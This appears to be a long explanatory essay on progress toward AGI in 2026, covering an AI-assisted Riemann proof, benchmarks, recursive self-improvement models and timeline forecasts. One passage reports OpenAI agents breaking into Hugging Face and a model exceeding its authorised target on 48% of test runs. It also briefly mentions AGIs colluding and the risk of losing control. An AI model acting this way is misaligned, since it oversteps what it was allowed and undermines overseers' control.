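When the researchers trained the model on the passages alone, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. After it had learnt to write better notes, it answered 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model.

But as the model took in more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An employee who forgot earlier work in this way would not get better at the job.

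SEAL is an old experiment for this field, and the model was tiny. Still, the features that helped Astra so much in September, retained reasoning and summaries, both compensate for weights that stay fixed. They are also much easier to inspect than changes to the weights, since an engineer can read a mistaken note and delete it.

People did much of the developing in these experiments. At MIT, they chose the passages, wrote the reward and decided when to train. Models now also help to build their successors, but under human direction.

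### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The evidence on new scientific knowledge changed greatly on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their subject. Riemann thought that all the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to describe. If he was right, the prime numbers stray from their average spacing about as little as they could.

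Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He directed it towards approaches he thought promising, and it proposed and developed arguments, taking on a growing share of the work. In International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with choosing the length of one chain of steps in the argument and admits that he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude “far outpaced me near the finish line”.

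He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. Because a valid formal proof may prove a different statement from the one intended, they also checked that it matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis and relied on no extra assumptions. Several independent programs checked the reasoning. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

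The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version about a wider family of functions, which would be a bigger result.

He made the announcement in the same week that Anthropic went public, so there was an obvious reason to publicise it. This hardly matters for the proof, because a proof-checking program gives the same result whatever the author's motives. It matters more for the account of who did what, which comes mainly from Alpöge, although he gave Claude generous credit and took less for himself.

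The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no person fully understands the proof yet (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He was excited but found it “slightly unsatisfying” that the proof came from AI. Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, and this one has so far established only that it is. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects to be satisfied with the proof because it passed a computer check, but says he still has to do the work of understanding it (Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

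The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president says the rules date from “a pre-AI era”. The delay is about recognition and understanding, and doesn't cast much doubt on the result.

People may have been closer to a solution than the long history suggests. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for publishing a proof he didn't fully understand (*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026)).

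### The other discoveries of 2026

OpenAI's claim came first, in September, and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI said its technology was key to the result, which leaves unclear how much its mathematicians contributed. Kontorovich talks about the problem as solved. His opinion is well informed, but it is weaker evidence than the formal checks on the Riemann proof.

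On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, so outsiders could check the logic without trusting OpenAI, though they would still have to confirm that each formal statement matched the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

One of the results OpenAI announced that day was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime and called it “a colossal shock”, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). By November mathematicians had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to read.

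People had posed all these problems, often long ago. Hassabis suggested a harder test, coming up with a question as fruitful as Riemann's, and these results don't meet it. But it would be unreasonable to require that for "new scientific knowledge", because a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would be one of the greatest in history even if they never posed a question of their own.

Outside mathematics, the evidence is much less clear. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes, which carry out chemical reactions in cells. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the *New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. The dispute is mainly about credit. If the group's findings shaped Claude's answer, Claude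 may have done useful analysis without discovering the system. Lean can't settle such a dispute, and biologists also have to confirm an enzyme's function with experiments.

In April, *ARC-AGI-3* described machines capable of “paradigm-shifting innovation” as still well out of reach. The Riemann proof has since made that assessment look less certain, though it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will change mathematics or is mainly an extremely long calculation.

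### Office work and everything else

Hogarth's remaining requirement, the ability to do any task that humans can, is the most demanding. Computer use is a good place to start because it makes up so much of office work. At Astra's launch, Brockman told Fortune that the model could “zip through spreadsheets” and fill out forms, often at superhuman speed. OpenAI also showed it completing an American tax form, designing a circuit board and looking for a flat.

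Demonstrations show a system at its best. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 but took about 40 minutes a task, so "superhuman speed" probably describes filling in forms better than longer work. These figures are also OpenAI's own. TNW reports that journalists compared saved copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five of its published results. The published rate at which Astra made things up, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the setup. If so, small leads over competitors mean very little.

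OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company says it scores 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, the set of realistic office tasks, at less than a third of the cost (International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)).

The same article reports a more revealing result from a test of financial analysis, in which the model has to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's public health insurance programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI had the model try each question five times, and it answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have about a 91% chance of being right on any one attempt.

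Even if an analyst is right 91% of the time, a manager might have to check every figure because the errors are hard to spot, and checking can take nearly as long as doing the work.

Unsupervised work also requires a system to stay within its instructions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when its task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement, though only on the company's own test, and OpenAI still had to hold back Astra's next version over safety concerns.

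Astra's abilities were also uneven. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index in September, the same score as the model it replaced. It had improved at long office tasks, and on a test of knowledge it was much less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. But it had become worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and working with very long texts. A person who had just mastered dozens of unfamiliar games would be unlikely to get worse at customer support.

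ARC Prize offers a plausible explanation in *ARC-AGI-3*. It argues that reasoning models do well in a field when their training covers enough of the field's knowledge and they can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions because it has a huge literature and Lean can check the answers. No such checker exists for advice to a family on caring for an elderly parent.

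Astra's success at the games counts against the first condition, because ARC Prize designed them to make specialised knowledge useless. It fits the second, because the games always show an agent when it has completed a level.

The explanation also suggests that progress will be slowest where work is hard to check automatically. Companies can build checkers for more kinds of office work, as they have for code, but it is hard to build one for good management or a well-taught lesson. Much human work is also physical. A plumber looking for a leak behind an old wall has to do manual work in an unfamiliar place, for a customer who may be wrong about the cause.

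### Verdicts

Hogarth described one machine that could do everything, but no single system has shown all the abilities for which there is good evidence. Astra solved the games, an internal version of Claude worked on the Riemann proof, and a separate Google model sorted the car parts.

| Hogarth's requirement | Do present systems meet it? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understands its environment without supervision | Yes in small games with fixed rules, but not shown in the physical world | A robot that works out what needs doing in an unfamiliar workshop |
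| Learns and develops by itself | Within a task, yes. Over months, not shown | A model that keeps getting better at a job without its developer retraining it or people correcting its notes |
| Generates new scientific knowledge | Yes in mathematics, with human direction. Disputed in biology | A laboratory discovery that other groups confirm and whose credit nobody disputes |
| Performs any task that humans can | No | Dependable work across most occupations, including physical ones |

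## Whether AGI would transform the world quickly

No present system can do every task that humans can. If one is built that can, the world might still take decades to change, as it did after electric power arrived, or it might change enormously within a few years. People who expect fast change tend to think about AI laboratories, where machines could build better machines, while those who expect slow change tend to think about hospitals, factories and courts.

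### Workers that can be copied

As Christiano pointed out, a developer that had one AI engineer and enough chips could run thousands of copies of it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how large such a workforce could be. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues counted 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily total by that figure gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

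The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing to run than today's models, and it sets none aside for customers. The copies would also need computing for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If 20 million copies had to share the machines that a few thousand researchers use now, most of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

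In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The economists Cunningham and colleagues dispute that this is certain. Better machines may also face harder problems, and the outcome depends on whether the machines improve faster than the problems get harder.

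### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, complains that people use the term in very different ways. In the loosest sense, computer chips have improved themselves for decades, because engineers use them to design better chips. In the strictest sense, AI must do all the work without people. The important question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

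Chan and colleagues answer it with a simple model. They assume that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips stays the same, and that better software lets the laboratory run proportionally more automated researchers:

Growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

- A is the quality of the software, or how much a laboratory can get out of the chips it has.
- λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research.
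- β measures how quickly research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas.
- c is a constant that sets the starting pace.

When A doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. But the next improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

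Using averages from historical data on three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling of quality then multiplies the pace by about 2.6 and divides it by about 2, for a net gain of 31%. They take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. The table compares their case with a steady one and with an invented case in which λ is 0.7 and β is 1:

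| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r ≈ 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 10 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 24 months | 4.5 months | 2 weeks |
| All nine | About 9 years | About 3.4 years | About 17 months |

After nine doublings, the software is 512 times better. In the last column, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the starting speed takes about five weeks. Progress starts at the same speed in all three columns, so we can't tell from rapid progress today which one describes our situation.

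There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 1.4. The plausible ranges for two of the three research areas extend well below 1. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, because people in a larger group usually duplicate some of one another's work. Computing power was growing at the same time, and the estimate probably attributes some of its effects to researchers. Chan and colleagues accept that this could make r look too high. They also point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make r look too low. For any technology, r must eventually fall below 1 because of physical limits.

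*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the threshold as a question of stability, not as a particular level of intelligence. Crossing it depends partly on how many easy ideas remain in a field, so a mediocre machine could cross it in a field with many left, even if a brilliant one could fail where they have run out.

### Four routes beyond AGI

Self-improvement is only one way in which AI might get past human level. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, describes four. The institute's essays give their authors' views and not Google's, as Constantin notes. Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sets a high standard for superintelligence. It must consistently beat large groups of experts at work that takes people years. The Russian article *Что будет после AGI* summarises his routes and their limits:

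- **Scale.** Developers build larger models, train them on more data and let them compute for longer on each question. Good data is running short, and each increase in size brings a smaller gain.
- **New methods.** A different design might fix weaknesses in continual learning or in forming new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether present designs can overcome these weaknesses.
- **Cooperation.** Millions of AGIs could work together like a company or a scientific community. Larger groups are harder to coordinate, and their members can spread errors or collude.
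- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI improves its own code, training methods and even chips. Each gain takes more effort than the last, and a system that misjudges its results may stop improving or get worse.

The routes can reinforce one another. Genewein concludes that restricting only one, for example by limiting the computing used for training, might not stop progress towards superintelligence.

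He estimates that a task that needs $1 billion of computing today might need only $1,000 worth in ten years. According to ITHome, he starts from three yearly trends: each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, algorithms become about 3 times as efficient, and the industry spends about 2.5 times as much on hardware. Together these trends multiply the effective supply of computing by about 11 each year, which he rounds down to 10.

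Only the first two trends make a given task cheaper, because spending more buys more chips without lowering the cost of using each one. Together they give a gain of 4.5 times a year (1.5 × 3), or about 3.4 million times over ten years, which would cut $1 billion to about $290. Genewein's figure of $1,000 is therefore slightly cautious given his own trends, since it needs a gain of only about 4 times a year.

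The answer depends heavily on the rate for algorithms:

| Yearly gain from algorithms, with hardware at 1.5 times | Cost of the $1 billion task after ten years |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 29 cents |
| 3 times | $290 |
| 2.5 times | $1,800 |
| 1.5 times | $300,000 |
| None | $17 million |

These rates are all plausible. The Russian summary gives Genewein's own range for algorithmic improvement as 3- to 6-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that puts the yearly gain in pre-training at 2.5-fold for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion depends on algorithms improving about 59,000-fold in a decade.

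These rates also describe training, while most of the cost of a task comes from running a finished model, which has become cheaper even faster. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of reaching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. For work that models can already do, $1,000 might turn out to be too high, but cheaper computing helps much less with work that no model can do.

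*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper that Genewein's essay grew out of, describes a thought experiment in which models stop improving as soon as they reach AGI, when developers can run only 1,000 of them. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, developers could run 100 million after five years, and it is hard to believe that such a group would be no more capable than people. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026) explains this thought experiment in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*.

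The figure of 100 million AGIs depends on spending as well as technology. If spending grows 2.5-fold each year, it will be 98 times as high after five years. At that rate, Alphabet's expected $205 billion for 2026 would reach about $20 trillion in 2031, roughly two-thirds of the current American economy. With constant spending, the 1,000 AGIs would become about 1.8 million. That would still be an enormous research staff, though Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

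Despite these numbers, Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI will most likely either stall before AGI or move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence, according to 一色's account of their DeepMind paper. They don't rule out an explosion. They note that growth in nature usually meets friction and flattens into an S-shaped curve, as Exame's *DeepMind traça os quatro caminhos da IA rumo à superinteligência* (2026) reports. They also deny that a superintelligence would be all-powerful or could certainly cure ageing, in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*.

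### The work that remains

Suppose an accountant spends 80% of the week on work that a machine can do instantly, and 20% on meetings with clients that take as long as ever. In a 40-hour week, only the eight hours of meetings remain. The accountant can now do five weeks' work in one week, and a faster machine would make no difference. The general rule is:

Greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that stays the same)

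This is the simplest argument for slow change, but the same arithmetic suggests that change could also be sudden. If the machine takes over 90% of the job instead of 80%, the limit rises from five times to ten, and at 99% it is a hundred. Automation could therefore have modest effects for years and then very large ones as it reaches the last few tasks. The limit also assumes that the remaining work has to stay as it is, when some clients might be happy to skip the meeting.

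The same rule applies to a whole economy, where the bottleneck limits how much output can rise but not how quickly. In an invented example, desk work accounts for 40% of all costs and becomes free while nothing else changes, so output can rise by at most two-thirds. Spread over twenty years, that rise would add about 2.6% a year to growth, which would be excellent. Over five years it would add about 11% a year, which no rich country has ever achieved.

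AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two kinds of algorithm and AI can improve only one. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls as the other kind comes to account for most of the cost. They call this a growth spurt. Some algorithms also have little room to improve, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are.

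In most other sciences, researchers have to wait for the results of physical experiments. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, doubts that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack the necessary concepts. New concepts are of little use until someone tests them, and a test can't go faster than the chemical reaction or the patients' response to treatment. If he is right, AI's growth would eventually depend on the speed of experiments rather than the supply of chips.

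AI could choose better experiments and run thousands at the same time. But a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, and regulators have good reasons to insist on such trials.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and changing how organisations work to make use of it. New AI methods may appear every few months, but the two expect the last stage to take decades.

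Factory owners were slow to benefit from electricity. Many first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. The economist Cowen says it took the United States 40 years to distribute electricity well.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its successes came after the doctor had noticed the problem. Hospitals have learnt to be careful for reasons like this, and they would still need to check a better model.

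They have since narrowed the claim. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong AGI, and that a strong AGI widely used in the near future would not be one. They therefore disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is near and how freely people would let it act.

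Electricity is also an imperfect guide. It needed wires and new machinery, while any office with an internet connection can use an AI model. Brockman's main claim for Astra was that it can use a screen and keyboard as a person does, so a firm needn't rebuild its software first. If a machine could do a whole job, a firm might not need to reorganise at all to use it, just as it needn't reorganise to take on a new employee. A new company staffed mostly by AI could also take business from old ones that refused to change.

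Cowen doesn't expect the adoption of strong AI to take 40 years, but he is sure it will take more than one or two. That seems about right, because law and medicine have licensing rules, and someone has to be responsible when things go wrong.

### Evidence from the laboratories

The laboratories would see a feedback loop first. Mathur reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, attributes the recent leap in its models' abilities to self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu also says that people will keep overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control.

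Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly six months, ending in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact number is somewhat suspect, but only a very large error could explain all of the rise.

Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work. If Claude did that share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. Claude presumably also helps with the parts it doesn't lead, which would add to the gain, but some of the 26% may be work that nobody would have done without it.

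Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and make three estimates:

1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.
2. To keep up the pace after such a doubling, a laboratory needs about twice as much research effort, because ideas get harder to find.
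3. AI makes research about 9% more productive for each point on the index.

Each point has to add about 15% for 4.5 points to double the research effort. At 9% per point, they increase it by only about half. By this calculation, the loop helps, but progress would still slow down if the companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out that it could soon sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that it isn't strong enough yet, but they cite an earlier version of the same calculation, so their agreement isn't really independent confirmation.

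The second estimate rests on an uncertain assumption, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while the researchers and chips behind them also triple. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts the gain at ten times a year. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. The answer depends on this rate of improvement, but experts disagree about it, and a few companies hold the data that would settle it.

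The third estimate relies on what engineers report about themselves. In a survey by METR, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while a report from Anthropic puts the figure at about 4 times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their effect.

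Other signs point to rapid change in how the laboratories work. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though the results may not grow in proportion to the computing used. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that each additional agent brings more waste and repetition, and predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an explosion in hindsight.

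A loop of AI improving AI could also become self-sustaining without changing much outside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the economy. AI might improve quickly at work that programs can check automatically, such as making an algorithm faster, but remain mediocre at managing a hotel. The results of 2026 seem to fit this pattern, as they are much stronger in mathematics than on office workflows.

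Some economists get much more dramatic results by including the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the equations must stop describing the real economy at some point before then. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research from the start, which is itself in doubt. It does show that explosive growth may require surprisingly little automation in the rest of the economy once AI does all software research.

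### Evidence from the rest of the economy

Outside the laboratories, AI's effects have been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. About 70% of the executives' firms used AI, but nine out of ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

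The survey came out before Astra, and executives may not notice savings that their staff keep to themselves. Economic statistics also miss some of the benefit. Researchers asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and found that the value to users was well above the companies' revenue. Even so, most firms use this general-purpose tool and few can see its effect in their results, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

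The clearest sign of disruption is in the employment of young workers. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to those in the least exposed occupations. There was no such decline among older workers in the same occupations. One explanation is that AI can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn from experience.

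Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and rising interest rates made them cut back at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that affected whole firms, and the gap remained, so AI is a likely cause of at least part of it. The change is serious for the people affected, but a 13% decline over nearly three years is an ordinary pace for a new technology and much slower than anything in the feedback models.

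People who expect rapid change can answer that their theory predicts this. If the big effects come only when AI takes over the last few tasks, the years before would show little change. The answer is fair, but it also means that years of little change aren't evidence for the theory.

### What to look for

The most informative sign that AI is speeding up AI research would be algorithms improving faster while a company's researchers and chips stayed the same. So far both have roughly tripled each year, so nobody can tell how much of the progress is due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports, because companies use their best systems internally before anyone outside sees them.

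Anthropic's index will soon provide a test too. If Claude led 80% of the research, the rule about remaining work would allow the pace to increase fivefold. If the pace still hadn't doubled, that would be strong evidence that experiments, computing or human judgement was holding progress back, and Good's intelligence explosion would look unlikely. If the pace doubled and stayed there while Claude led only 40%, that would suggest the feedback is stronger than the rule allows.

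If AI adds about 1.4% to productivity in three years, as the executives forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about that period. Productivity in rich countries usually grows by 1% or 2% a year, so several years at 5% or more would be hard to explain if AI were a normal technology. It would also matter if the fall in employment spread from beginners to experienced workers, whose knowledge is harder to find in books.

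The best evidence for rapid change might come from medicine. If new drugs went from first idea to ordinary patients in three years instead of ten or more, without becoming less safe, AI would have overcome slow experiments, cautious regulators and old habits.

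## When AGI might come and why forecasts deserve doubt

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the next century. How fast it would then change the world is a separate question.

### Current forecasts

Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, after a run of scientific results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

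In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones instead of AGI. One is a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The other is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

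Demis Hassabis said in August that AGI was two to three years away. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

Larger groups mostly give later dates. The site Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and about 1,800 people have answered its question on "weakly general AI". The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their most recent forecasts. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

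| Forecaster | When stated | What they forecast | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
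| Hassabis | August 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", one system that passes four tests | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", with harder tests that include robotics | Median October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI exists before 2100 |
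| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | AGI exists before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | No major disruption to science |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The forecast's midpoint is 2050 only if that happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%).

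Wording explains a lot of the spread. The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, and a machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every occupation. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects how researchers react to the words "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions.

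Different definitions don't fully explain why forecasts disagree. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's definition of AGI, yet the project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's midpoint is more than twenty years later. The two groups therefore disagree about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement among people with similar training who work in one organisation and look at the same data.

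### Where the dates come from

Surveys and forecasting sites draw on many people's knowledge and judgement, but being good at building AI is different from being good at predicting it. Forecasters usually earn trust by being right about similar events. No forecast of AGI is generally agreed to have come true yet, so nobody has such a record on AGI itself.

Compute models base their forecasts on the resources that go into AI. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, describes a famous forecast of this kind, made in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, "effective compute", which counts better software as well as more chips, grew about 100,000-fold. Aschenbrenner expected another 100,000-fold increase by 2027 and a similar jump in ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschool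 child and GPT-4 to a good school-leaver, and expected the next model to outperform people with doctorates. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The supply of compute can at least be measured. The New Atlantis cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight or nine months. At that rate, they would account for a factor of about 50 over four years, leaving a factor of about 2,000 to come from chips and other gains. The second half of Aschenbrenner's argument, from compute to ability, is an analogy with school years.

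Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every claim about the speed of AI progress has a problem because no unit of AI ability always represents the same improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. A chart can therefore show progress speeding up or slowing down depending on what its maker put on the vertical axis.

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model, which estimates how much effective compute it would take to replace a company's programmers, then when a laboratory will have that much. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a new way to estimate the compute required, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The method subtracts one from the speed-up factor and assumes that the result keeps doubling. For example, if AI makes engineers twice as fast today, the result is 1. If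 that doubles every six months, engineers would be three times as fast in six months, five times as fast in a year and nine times as fast in eighteen months.

The project's November dates for its Superhuman AI Researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. The dates changed mainly because of a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress roughly twice as fast as in the past (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, at Anthropic's insistence.

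Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Because the model missed by so much for unknown reasons, it is a weak guide to the following year, though this time it underestimated the acceleration.

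### Extending METR's line

Extrapolation continues a measured trend. The trend people use most for AI comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, they combined three tests because no single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The tasks range from one-second jobs to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours.

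METR then fits a curve to each model's results. It can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- P(t) is the model's chance of completing it.
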